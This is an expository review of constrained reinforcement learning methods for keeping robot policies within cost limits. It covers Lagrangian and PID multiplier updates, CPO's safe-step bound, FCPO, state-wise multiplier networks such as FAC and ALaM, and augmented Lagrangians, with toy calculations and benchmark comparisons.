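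Rescaling the gradients may make the split worse. Training settles when the reward gradient and the weighted cost gradient cancel out. Rescaling gives the two gradients equal length before λ is applied, so if the gradients were exact, they could cancel only at λ = 1. With any lower weight the robot would keep increasing reward, and with any higher one it would keep cutting cost. Noise makes the balance point less exact in practice, but on all four running tasks, λ* was above 1 for the limit of 25 and below 1 for the limit of 400, as expected. The study may therefore make fixed weights look more fragile than they would be with ordinary gradients.

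On Ant, the fixed weight had the opposite problem, with a low cost but a poor average reward. It would rank first on cost alone, at 0.5, but its reward averaged −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so some runs must have ended with enormous negative rewards. The plain update's reward averaged 3,387 with a standard deviation of 23.

On PointGoal with a limit of 25 hazard steps per episode, all three methods exceeded the limit on average. The fixed weight and the plain update were each over by half a step, or 2 per cent, and PID was over by 23 per cent.

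Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, so that unlucky runs also comply. How much reward this margin sacrifices depends on the frontier. On PointButton, PID's cost had a standard deviation of 8.4. If costs follow a bell curve with that spread, the average would have to be about 11 for 95 per cent of runs to stay under 25, and policies with a cost near 11 got almost no reward on this task. On PointCircle, a similar margin would lose only a few per cent of the reward.

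### No consistent winner

Across the sixteen combinations of task and cost limit, the plain update was best seven times, PID six times and the fixed weight twice. No method was best on PointGoal at a limit of 25. Walker2d was the only task where the same method was best at both limits. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the cost limit.

The results support the first part of this better than the second. Many of the wins are so narrow that another ten seeds could reverse them. On PointButton with a limit of 25, PID won because its average cost was 0.15 below the limit, with a standard deviation of 8.4. On PointPush with a limit of 10, PID earned a reward of 2.0 and the plain update earned 0.6, but PID lost because its average cost was 10.7, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Some of the changes in winner from one limit to another may be real, but chance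 alone would also produce many of them.

The methods differed more clearly in how often they met the cost limit. The plain update's average cost was within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases and never more than 11 per cent over it. PID and the fixed weight each met the limit in 9 cases, even though Spoor and colleagues had used 250 runs per task to choose the fixed weight. PID's worst average cost was 27.5, with a limit of 10.

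### A PID controller with almost no proportional term

PID's results come from a single setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. Spoor and colleagues describe this as the most common configuration in practice and acknowledge that a broader search would be more informative. FSRL, another software library for safe reinforcement learning, has much higher default gains of 0.05 for the proportional term, 0.0005 for the integral term and 0.1 for the derivative term.

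The gap to the original PID experiments is even larger. Their main sweeps used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, but most of those runs did not rescale the gradients, so λ had a different meaning. The reward-scaling test is a closer match because Stooke and colleagues ran PointGoal with a limit of 25 and rescaled the gradients. They used a proportional gain of 0.1 and an integral gain of 0.001, which are 1,000 times and 10 times the values in the newer study.

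These factors could be ten times too large. A gain multiplies the excess cost, so dividing all costs by 10 has the same effect as dividing the gains by 10. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their settings, but don't specify whether the controller receives the scaled cost. The PID code in OmniSafe, the library that Spoor and colleagues used, applies the gains to the unscaled excess. If Stooke and colleagues' controller did receive scaled costs, its proportional gain was still effectively 100 times as large as in Spoor and colleagues' experiments, and the integral gains were effectively equal.

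The ratio of the proportional gain to the integral gain avoids this problem because any scaling of the cost cancels out. It was 100 in the older test and 1 in the newer study. With a ratio of 1, the proportional term is no larger than one round's addition to the integral. At an excess cost of 20, it adds 0.002 to a λ that started at 1. The proportional term damps the oscillations, so the newer study effectively tested a slow integral rule with almost no damping.

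On PointGoal with a limit of 10, PID was still 17 over the limit when training ended, and λ was rising by only about 0.0017 per round. At that rate, raising λ by another 1 would take 11 million steps, nearly a third of the whole run.

The plain update was much faster, with a learning rate of 0.035. Its exact speed depends on the optimizer, which the user selects in OmniSafe. With an excess of 10, simple gradient steps would change λ by 0.35 per round, while an optimizer such as Adam, which normalises its steps, would change it by around 0.035. PID's integral term would change it by 0.001. The study is therefore good evidence that PID needs tuning, but it doesn't show whether a well-tuned PID rule would beat the plain update across these tasks.

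The study also covers only one learning algorithm, PPO, in depth. Spoor and colleagues ran a smaller test of soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, on PointCircle with 15 weights and five seeds. SAC's frontier had a different shape, and PPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and cost. The λ* values for PPO are therefore a poor guide for other algorithms, even on the same task.

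### Rankings at a single cost limit

OmniSafe's benchmark tables compare safe learning algorithms on 14 tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. This limit falls just past the steep part of PointCircle's frontier, at the edge of the flat part of Hopper's, and at a point on PointButton's where the robot has already lost most of its reward. An average rank over such tasks mixes easy requirements with severe ones, so a method that ranks well on average may do badly at the limit a particular designer needs.

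Even with the limit held at 25, rankings can change with the training setup. In the first version of their study, Spoor and colleagues found that the plain update beat the best fixed weight on PointPush. In the enlarged version, which used larger networks and a higher starting λ, the plain update earned slightly less than the fixed weight (4.4 against 5.0), and both exceeded the limit.

Testing several limits can also show that a method barely responds to them. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a sweep on FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium driving task, using a variant of PPO-Lagrangian. With limits of 15, 25 and 35, the cost ranged only from 40.7 to 46.5 and the reward stayed close to 63.8. This was one seed trained for only a million steps, so the penalty may not have had time to take effect. Still, a test at 25 alone would have shown an ordinary violation, but not that changing the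 limit made almost no difference.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task with at least two limits, one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part. For example, they suggest 20 and 150 for PointCircle, 50 and 150 for PointButton, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. Their own comparison used few of these values. The Point robot's limits of 10 and 25 were both strict, so the results don't show which method is best when a navigation limit is loose. Filling such gaps takes fairly little compute. Testing one method on one task at two limits with ten seeds needs 20 runs, which at the study's 23 core-hours per run would take a 16-core computer a little over a day.

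## Constrained Policy Optimization and its safe-step bound

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) builds the cost limit into every policy update instead of penalizing cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first general-purpose method to guarantee that every policy during training, not just the last one, nearly meets the limit. The proof holds, but at common settings the bound allows more cost than any policy could incur.

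### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

CPO has to choose a new policy π′ that meets the cost limit before anyone has run it. An exact formula links its cost to that of the current policy π:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C] / (1 − γ)

A_C is the cost advantage, which is how much more cost an action leads to than π would incur on average from the same state. The discount γ makes each step count γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

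The average in this formula is over the states that π′ will visit, and there is no data on those yet, so CPO uses the states that π visited instead. This substitution is accurate for small policy changes, so CPO also limits how far the policy may move. It keeps the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over states, below a step limit δ, which was 0.01 in the 2017 experiments. The policies within this limit form the trust region, an idea from TRPO.

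### One update, step by step

A neural network has too many weights to solve this problem directly, so CPO simplifies it. Let x be the change in the weights, g the slope of the reward, b the slope of the cost, and c = J_C − d the current excess cost. The update solves

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Reward and cost are now linear in x. The step limit is quadratic in x, and its matrix H describes how strongly each change in the weights alters the action probabilities. With a single cost limit, the solution depends on two multipliers, and Achiam and colleagues give an explicit formula for both. One multiplier is for the step limit, and the other is the penalty weight λ from the Lagrangian methods, except that CPO computes it from scratch at every update.

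Suppose a toy policy has two weights, H is the identity matrix, and δ = 0.01, so a step can be at most 0.141 long. Increasing either weight raises the reward at the same rate, g = (1, 1), but only the second weight affects the cost, b = (0, 20). The cost limit is 25.

| Current cost | Step x | Predicted cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.100, 0.100) | 22 | 0 |
| 24 | (0.132, 0.050) | 25 | 0.03 |
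| 27 | (0.100, −0.100) | 25 | 0.10 |
| 30 | (0, −0.141) | 27.2 | recovery step |

When the cost is 20, the best step for reward stays within the limit and λ is zero. At 24, the same step would raise the cost to 26, so CPO relies more on the harmless first weight. At 27, CPO uses the whole update to return to the limit and gains no reward.

When the cost is 30, no step inside the trust region can bring it down to 25. CPO then leaves reward out of the update and takes the longest permitted step that lowers the cost, x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b.

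The last stage is a backtracking line search. The program tries the full step, then shortens it until the estimated cost and the KL divergence, both computed without the straight-line approximation, are within their limits. These estimates still come from the old batch of experience, because the new policy has not run yet. The line search can therefore catch errors from the simplified problem, but not errors from noisy data or from using the old policy's states.

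### An immediate response to violations

The last column of the table shows the strongest argument for CPO, which immediately sets the right λ for the current excess and has no multiplier learning rate to tune. With the plain multiplier update and a learning rate of 0.001, an excess of 2 raises λ by 0.002 per round, so λ would take 50 rounds to reach 0.10. A higher rate is faster but can cause oscillation.

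Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five simulated tasks. In the Circle tasks, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe strip. In the Gather tasks, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit and held it there. A Lagrangian method with the same trust-region updates often over- or under-corrected. In the Circle task with the four-legged Ant robot, the Lagrangian method roughly kept to the limit until about iteration 350, when Ant learned to run. The cost then spiked because λ could not rise fast enough for the new behaviour.

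Starting λ at 1,000 kept the Point robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalty weights were no easier to choose. On the Ant robot's Circle task, a weight of 1 led to very high constraint costs, while at a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn reward.

The comparison was limited because Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. On four of the five tasks, they also trained both methods on a stricter cost, which added a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This safety margin, called cost shaping, removed almost all of CPO's remaining violations.

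### A permitted excess of 1,400

The guarantee comes from bounding the error of using the old policy's states. Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ E[A_C + 2γεD / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

where the average now runs over the old policy's states. D is the share of action probability that differs between the two policies in a state. ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. The first term is the predicted change in cost, which CPO keeps within the limit. The second covers the worst that can happen when the new policy reaches different states.

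A KL divergence of at most δ keeps the average of D at or below √(δ/2), which is 7 per cent for δ = 0.01. Substituting this gives the bound on the cost after one update:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the bound permits an excess of about 1,400. Here ε = 1 means that in the worst state the new policy's choice of action adds one discounted hazard step. The square root, √(2δ), is 0.141, and multiplying it by γ and ε gives 0.140, which is then divided by (1 − γ)², or 0.0001.

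If the cost is at most 1 per step, the largest possible discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 100, so even a robot that never left a hazard would be well within the bound. With the discount of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, the permitted excess is about 5,630, while the largest possible cost is 200. At γ = 0.99, the bound could rule something out only if ε were below about 0.07.

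The squared factor is the main problem. One factor of 100 arises because a slightly worse choice at every step adds up over a long future. The other arises because each changed action can lead to different states, where the policy's later choices may be worse. The bound covers the case where all of these changes lead towards danger. This rarely happens in real updates, so actual violations are usually far smaller than the bound.

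Smaller steps would tighten the bound, but they would have to be very small. With ε fixed at 1, cutting the permitted excess to 1 would take a δ of about five billionths. In practice, ε also shrinks as the policy changes less. If it shrank in proportion to step length, δ would still have to be 1,400 times smaller than 0.01.

Achiam and colleagues knew about this trade-off. They first derived an update that guarantees the limit exactly, but replaced it with the trust region because the first update's steps could be too small when the discount factor is close to 1. The formula implies only that violations shrink as the steps shrink, which is weaker than the claim by Kushwaha and colleagues that the bounded error keeps training safe.

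### Where the predictions go wrong

The bound also assumes that CPO uses the true costs and advantages and solves the original problem exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis, notes that both its own bounds and CPO's leave out the error from estimating the costs and advantages.

That error can be large. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5. With a cost limit of 25, CPO can easily treat an unsafe policy as safe.

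CPO has no multiplier learning rate, but it is sensitive to other settings, including ones that cause errors in the slope b. On the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that their advantage estimator greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient when one of its parameters was set to 1, which led CPO to take unsafe steps. Lowering the parameter to 0.5 fixed the problem, and 0.92 worked nearly as well. In the toy problem, for example, suppose the cost is 27 and the slope is estimated as 20 but is really 10. CPO takes a step of −0.1 to remove the whole excess of 2, but the step removes only 1.

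Learned cost estimates can also be too low, which makes dangerous actions look acceptable. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this with a version of CPO that adds an internally generated cost to the constraint.

Linearisation causes a different error. The cost of a neural network policy is a nonlinear function of its weights, so a linear approximation is accurate only near the current weights. The line search corrects some of this error by shortening the step.

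The last weakness is that CPO may start from an infeasible policy. A robot with a randomly initialised policy may be far over the limit, and CPO then takes recovery steps that ignore reward. The bound doesn't cover these steps, because it applies only when the update problem has a solution.

### CPO in Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray and colleagues ran CPO on all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds per task. Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, co-wrote the study. The table shows averages as percentages of unconstrained PPO's figures. Excess cost counts only the cost above the limit at the end of training, while cost rate covers all of training.

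| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |

CPO removed about 40 per cent of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed more than 97 per cent. CPO earned much more reward, but largely by exceeding the cost limit.

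The results varied by robot. On the Point tasks, CPO earned as much reward as PPO with 35 per cent of PPO's excess cost. On the four-legged Doggo, CPO earned 55 per cent of PPO's reward and exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO did. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo's cost down, but the robot hardly learned anything. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5 per cent of PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian earned none.

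Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their result contradicts the earlier one. They blame CPO's approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the 2017 tasks. They also ran CPO without cost shaping, so they did not test the full 2017 method. They tuned all the methods by hand and warn that none of the results shows a method at its best.

The Lagrangian methods also had noisy estimates and no cost shaping, but they mostly met the limit. One likely reason is that λ accumulates past violations and CPO does not. Suppose the limit is 25 and the true cost after every update is 2 higher than predicted. CPO would target 25 and land at 27 every time. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising until the excess disappeared, although the same slow accumulation also causes oscillation.

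### Projection and reshaped trust regions

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) changed how the update handles infeasible policies. Its method, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward inside the trust region, ignoring the cost limit. It then projects the result onto the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit. PCPO needs no line search or separate recovery rule.

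In the toy problem with a cost of 30, PCPO first moves by (0.1, 0.1) and then projects to (0.1, −0.25), with a predicted cost of 25. CPO's recovery step reaches only 27.2. But PCPO's combined step is 0.27 long, nearly twice what the trust region allows, so its prediction is less reliable. The bound that Yang and colleagues prove reflects this by permitting more excess cost when the starting violation is larger. For this step, it permits about twice as much excess as for a feasible start with the same ε. Across two robot tasks and two traffic tasks, they report 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15 per cent more reward than earlier methods.

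Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, changed the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. Their method, C-TRPO, does this by accounting for the cost limit when it measures policy change. If a policy exceeds the limit anyway, C-TRPO also uses a recovery step that only lowers cost, as Belouadah and colleagues describe.

### FCPO's single rule for safe and unsafe policies

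Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a recovery step by letting the update miss the limit at a price. Their method, FCPO, solves

maximise predicted reward − σ · max(0, predicted cost − d)

inside the trust region. Cost below the limit is free, and each unit above it costs σ. This problem has a solution wherever the policy starts. If σ is at least as large as the correct multiplier, the solution is also the same as with a strict limit, provided that the limit is within reach. In the toy problem at a cost of 27, any σ above 0.10 gives exactly CPO's step.

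The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which makes it hard to optimise. FCPO therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into three easier steps. It introduces a slack variable ξ for the gap between the limit and the predicted cost, which is negative when the policy is over the limit. The first step improves the policy, with a quadratic penalty for any mismatch between ξ and the actual gap. The second step updates ξ. The third adds the remaining mismatch, multiplied by a constant ρ, to a multiplier λ. The policy step uses PPO's clipping, so FCPO avoids the computationally demanding calculations with H. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, CPO took 22 to 32 per cent longer to run than FCPO.

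Sun and colleagues point out that the resulting weight on cost contains an accumulated error, a current error and a rate of change, like a PID controller. FCPO thus brings back a multiplier that accumulates error, and ρ acts as its learning rate. This may make FCPO more robust to biased predictions than CPO, but it requires choosing a learning rate for the multiplier, which CPO does not.

The theory has the same gap as CPO's. Sun and colleagues prove that violations never increase if σ is large enough, but only for a version with an explicit penalty for policy change. The practical version drops this penalty because it would make the steps too small. Its bound contains the same excess term as CPO's, with the same squared factor, plus any violation that remains in ξ.

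They compared FCPO with four other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The table shows reward and then cost for CPO, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, and FCPO on seven of the tasks. It omits CarCircle, where the published figures for CPO are identical to those for another method, probably because of a copying error.

| Task | CPO | PID | FCPO |
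|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 87.0; 15.0 | 86.6; 46.9 | 96.2; 13.7 |
| PointGoal | 20.0; 26.5 | 9.4; 28.6 | 21.3; 29.8 |
| CarGoal | 22.5; 30.3 | 12.2; 24.6 | 24.0; 31.4 |
| Ant | 3,031; 14.3 | 3,271; 30.0 | 3,336; 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,844; 21.0 | 3,002; 2.2 | 3,053; 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5; 26.7 | 41.3; 23.2 | 147.4; 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388; 0.2 | 6,408; 36.5 | 6,620; 5.9 |

FCPO earned the most reward on every task in the table. Counting CarCircle, it met the limit on six of the eight tasks, while CPO met it on four and PID on three. But Sun and colleagues trained the evaluated models with one fixed seed and varied only the evaluation seeds, so these figures do not measure variation between training runs. Their training curves do cover five runs per method, and FCPO's spread was usually the narrowest.

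FCPO's failures were on the two Goal tasks, where its cost was higher than CPO's. Sun and colleagues tried penalties (σ) of 5, 10, 20 and 40, but the cost stayed between 27 and 34 on PointGoal and between 29 and 30 on CarGoal. If the penalty had been too small, an eightfold increase should have clearly lowered the cost. The errors more likely come from the cost estimates or the approximate policy step, much as Ray and colleagues concluded about CPO in 2019.

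## A separate penalty weight for every state

PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FCPO weight cost by the same multiplier wherever the robot is. This suits a limit on average cost, which is a single constraint. A state-wise constraint is a separate constraint for every state, so each state needs its own multiplier, λ(s). The multiplier should be zero in the middle of an empty floor and high just outside a hazard.

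Jiaming Zhang, Yujie Yang and colleagues argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that penalising the total violation across all states with a single multiplier, λ, usually makes the policy too cautious in safe states and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones. The alternative is a separate multiplier for each state, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no program can store them all. A second neural network, the multiplier network, therefore takes the state as input and outputs its multiplier, λ(s).

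### FAC and what λ(s) measures

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) trained a network of this kind. The method, FAC, requires the expected discounted cost to stay within d from every starting state, not just on average over starting states. This limit still allows some hazard steps if d is above zero.

From some states, no policy can stay safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, a crash is unavoidable. In theory, λ(s) identifies these states. It is zero where the limit has no effect on the best policy, positive where the limit restricts the policy, and grows without bound where no policy can meet the limit. In practice, Ma and colleagues treated any value above 2 as infinite. In one episode of the Point robot's button task, λ(s) exceeded 2 when moving blocks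 got in the way. The robot turned round and waited, and λ(s) fell once the path was clear.

FAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC) and trains the multiplier network by gradient ascent. If ξ stands for the network's weights, β for its learning rate and Q_C for the estimated future cost of an action, the update is

ξ ← ξ + β(Q_C(s, a) − d)∇λ_ξ(s)

This method passes the plain multiplier update through a neural network. On two Safety Gym tasks, Ma and colleagues allowed unsafe actions in at most 10 per cent of steps and counted how many of 100 test episodes broke that limit.

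| Task | FAC | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, buttons | 3 | 52 | 66 | 73 |
| Car, goal | 8 | 69 | 47 | 77 |

FAC averaged only about 6 per cent unsafe actions, though, while the two Lagrangian methods averaged 10 to 12 per cent. A single multiplier with a limit of 6 per cent would also have produced fewer bad episodes, but the comparison doesn't include one. FAC earned less reward than every other method on both tasks.

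Ma and colleagues give a theorem that FAC's best reward is at least as high as the best reward under an average limit. This is hard to reconcile with another of their theorems, that any policy that meets the state-wise limit also meets the average one if every starting state can be made safe. In that case the average limit allows at least as many policies, so its best reward can't be lower than FAC's.

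They acknowledge that FAC still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated. To reduce these problems, they updated the multiplier less often than the policy and delayed its training until the cost was close to the limit. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, capped λ(s) so that it could not grow to infinity in states where no policy can stay safe. In driving research, *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) combines a multiplier network with PPO.

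### How an error spreads to the state next door

Like a single multiplier, a multiplier network can lag behind the policy and overshoot. Its outputs also all depend on the same weights, so changing λ in one state changes it in similar states. This normally makes neural networks useful, because they can handle states they have never seen, but it is a problem at the edge of a hazard, where two almost identical states need very different multipliers.

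In this invented example, three neighbouring states lie in a row, and only the right one is inside a hazard. The excess cost is −0.2 in the left and middle states and +1 in the right one. All three multipliers start at 0.5, and each update adds half of a state's excess cost to its multiplier. In the network, half of every change to a state's multiplier also carries over to the multiplier of the adjacent state.

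| | Left (safe) | Middle (safe) | Right (hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, separate multipliers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Round 1, network | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Round 2, network | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Round 3, network | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.35 |

The middle state is safe, so its multiplier should fall to 0.40, but the leak from the hazard raises it to 0.60. Suppose the policy then learns to avoid the hazard, but the cost estimates do not yet reflect this. Round 2 repeats the same update, and the middle multiplier reaches 0.70 when it should be 0.30, so the robot now avoids a safe place.

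By round 3 the robot no longer visits the hazard, so the training data comes only from the other two states. Their multipliers fall, and the leak pulls the hazard's multiplier down too, although the hazard is still just as dangerous. If this continues, the robot will eventually drive into the hazard again. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues say that multiplier networks oscillate more than single multipliers because penalties become excessive in safe states near hazards and are forgotten in dangerous ones.

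### Three ways to punish a violation

One remedy is to add a term that responds to the violation immediately, without waiting for λ to change. Let g again be the excess cost, J_C − d. The table shows three such terms and how each works on its own in the earlier toy problem, where reward and cost both equal x, the limit is 1 and the correct multiplier is 1.

| Term | Subtracted from reward | Where x settles |
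|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | κ·max(0, g) | at 1 if κ > 1, nowhere if κ < 1 |
| Logarithmic barrier | −(1/t)·log(−g) | at 1 − 1/t |
| Quadratic penalty | (ρ/2)·max(0, g)² | at 1 + 1/ρ |

With a fixed penalty of κ = 0.9, each violation still gains more than the penalty takes away, so x grows forever. With κ = 20 and a step size of 0.1, x moves from just above 1 to about −0.9 in one step and then needs 19 steps to climb back. Yu and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on a simulated drone that had to follow a circle while staying between two heights. Training with the fixed penalty earned more reward than their own method, but the drone broke the height limits.

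*IPO* (2019) gives PPO a logarithmic barrier that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below. A small t keeps the policy needlessly far from the limit. At t = 2, x settles at 0.5, which loses half the reward. Belouadah and colleagues point out that a larger t follows the limit more closely but makes the gradient near it steeper. At t = 50 the best x is 0.98, but a step from 0.97 lands at 1.003, where the logarithm is undefined. The policy therefore has to start within the limit and stay there, and a randomly initialised network may start outside it.

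The quadratic penalty is smooth and works from any starting point, but like a purely proportional λ, it exerts no force at the limit, so x always settles above the limit. Raising ρ shrinks the excess until the corrections become too large for the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a ρ above 20, x jumps back and forth across the limit and never settles.

### Curvature where the friction was missing

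The augmented Lagrangian keeps the multiplier and adds the quadratic penalty. As long as λ + ρg is positive, training minimises

−J_R + λg + (ρ/2)g²

The gradient of the last two terms is (λ + ρg)∇g, so the weight on cost is λ + ρg. With a single multiplier, ρg is the proportional term from PID control. λ keeps the weight positive at g = 0, where the quadratic penalty alone has zero slope, so x settles at exactly 1 and ρ can stay moderate.

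The damping comes from curvature. In the spring equation, nothing guaranteed that the friction matrix A was positive. The quadratic term changes this matrix to

A = ∇²f + (λ + ρg)∇²g + ρ∇g∇gᵀ

The last part is never negative, and it acts along the direction in which the cost changes fastest. In the toy problem it equals ρ, which adds friction to a system that had none. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) adapts Platt and Barr's energy argument to cost limits. It shows that the energy of the oscillation keeps falling near a local optimum if the coefficient is large enough, but this is not guaranteed far from the optimum.

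Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), combined this objective with PPO and a single multiplier. In their method, APPO, the coefficient ρ is also the multiplier's learning rate, so λ becomes max(0, λ + ρg) after each update. They show that near the optimum the remaining violation is roughly the error in λ divided by ρ. APPO therefore increases ρ whenever the violation exceeds 1/ρ, so the designer doesn't have to find the right value in advance.

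APPO had the highest or joint highest average reward among methods within the cost limit on seven of eight tasks, and PID narrowly beat it on the eighth. On Point's Goal task, APPO earned 23.6 at a cost of 24.3, just under the limit of 25. PID earned 11.3 there, similar to its results in later comparisons. The logarithmic barrier exceeded the same limit on Car's Button task, with a cost of 60.5. APPO's average cost on that task was 23.9, but the 95 per cent interval was ±52.3, so a good average is a poor guide to any single result.

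### One cycle of ALaM

Jiaming Zhang and colleagues extended this approach from a single multiplier to a network in a method called ALaM. It uses F(s), the expected discounted number of future hazard steps from state s, which is zero only if the robot never enters a hazard again. They relaxed the requirement from F ≤ 0 to F ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. With a discount of 0.99, F = 0.1 corresponds to a steady rate of one hazard step in 1,000, which is far stricter than the usual limit of 25.

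The version they tested adds ALaM to SAC and repeats these steps:

1. The robot acts, and the program stores each step in a memory that holds two million.
2. The program updates two estimates of future reward and two of future cost. It uses the lower reward estimate and the higher cost estimate, so that errors lean towards caution.
3. The policy takes a gradient step on a batch of 256 stored states. In each state, the weight on cost is λ(s) + ρF(s), or zero if that sum is negative.
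4. After every 200 policy updates, the program computes a target max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)) for each state in a batch. It then takes five small gradient steps to bring the multiplier network's outputs closer to these targets.
5. If the overall violation exceeds 1/ρ, the program raises ρ by 1 per cent, up to a maximum of 5.

Step 4 is supervised regression, the usual way to train a network on known answers. It replaces FAC's gradient ascent, which pushes each multiplier up or down without accounting for where the others end up. In the three-state illustration, the targets after round 1 are 0.40, 0.40 and 1.00. The first regression step can give the same result as gradient ascent, with the middle multiplier at 0.60. The second step lowers that multiplier because it is above its target of 0.40. After five steps, the multipliers are 0.39, 0.45 and 0.99.

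This correction works only if the targets stay fixed for all five steps. They do in the theory, but the published loss function computes them from the network's current output. If the program recalculates them at every step, each step again points in the same direction as gradient ascent, except where the target is zero. Regression also can't protect the multipliers of hazards that no longer appear in the data. The large memory helps because it holds half of the four-million-step run.

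Jiaming Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that reward is concave and F is convex in the policy, that each policy update finds the exact minimum, and that the networks can represent any function perfectly. The last assumption rules out the leak between neighbouring states, so the proof doesn't cover the problem ALaM was designed to solve.

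### Steadier curves on eight tasks

The experiments cover eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. Four of the seven baselines also use SAC, with a plain multiplier, a PID-controlled multiplier, FAC's multiplier network or APPO's augmented Lagrangian. A fifth, from *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), maximises reward in states it classifies as feasible and minimises danger everywhere else, instead of weighing reward against cost. The last two, P3O and CRPO, learn only from newly collected data.

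The plain multiplier and FAC's network oscillated strongly. PID and APPO's method reduced the oscillation, but often ended with less reward. On the button tasks, the plain multiplier, P3O and CRPO far exceeded the cost limit, while PID, FAC and feasible policy iteration were too conservative to get much reward. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost, and much narrower confidence intervals.

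The results appear as training curves and as scores rescaled between each task's worst and best methods, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The training may also have been too short for P3O and CRPO, because methods that discard old experience usually need more than four million steps. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO for 35 million.

An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, replaced the regression with gradient ascent and kept the quadratic term. Training oscillated more, and both reward and safety got worse. This is good evidence that the multiplier update matters. No test kept the regression and removed the quadratic term, so how much that term contributes by itself is less clear.

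Maps of λ(s) on the Goal task fit the three-state picture. When the robot moves faster, ALaM's multipliers rise around the hazards, because braking takes longer, and fall inside them, because the robot leaves sooner. FAC's network separates safe from dangerous places poorly, and at high speed it assigns a high multiplier almost everywhere. ALaM's maps stay sensible even at speeds the robot rarely reached in training, which suggests the network could also serve as a warning system.

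### ALGD and the shape of the Lagrangian

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, attribute the instability to the shape of the Lagrangian. Their policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps (five in their experiments). A diffusion policy can give high probability to several different actions, such as passing a hazard on the left or on the right, whereas SAC's policy spreads its choices around a single action.

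The Lagrangian can be pictured as a landscape over possible actions, where lower ground means higher reward and lower cost. Each refinement step moves the action downhill. The landscape is built from neural network estimates, so early in training it is full of bumps that lead to poor actions. The whole landscape also changes whenever λ changes. A plot for a small wheeled robot after 100 training episodes showed that the ordinary Lagrangian was jagged.

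Their method, ALGD, uses the augmented Lagrangian instead. The quadratic term adds the curvature ρ∇Q_c∇Q_cᵀ near the cost limit h, where Q_c is the estimated future cost of an action. This creates a smooth valley around the safe actions. ALGD has a single λ rather than a multiplier network, but its weight on cost, λ + ρ(Q_c − h), still varies with the state and the action because Q_c does.

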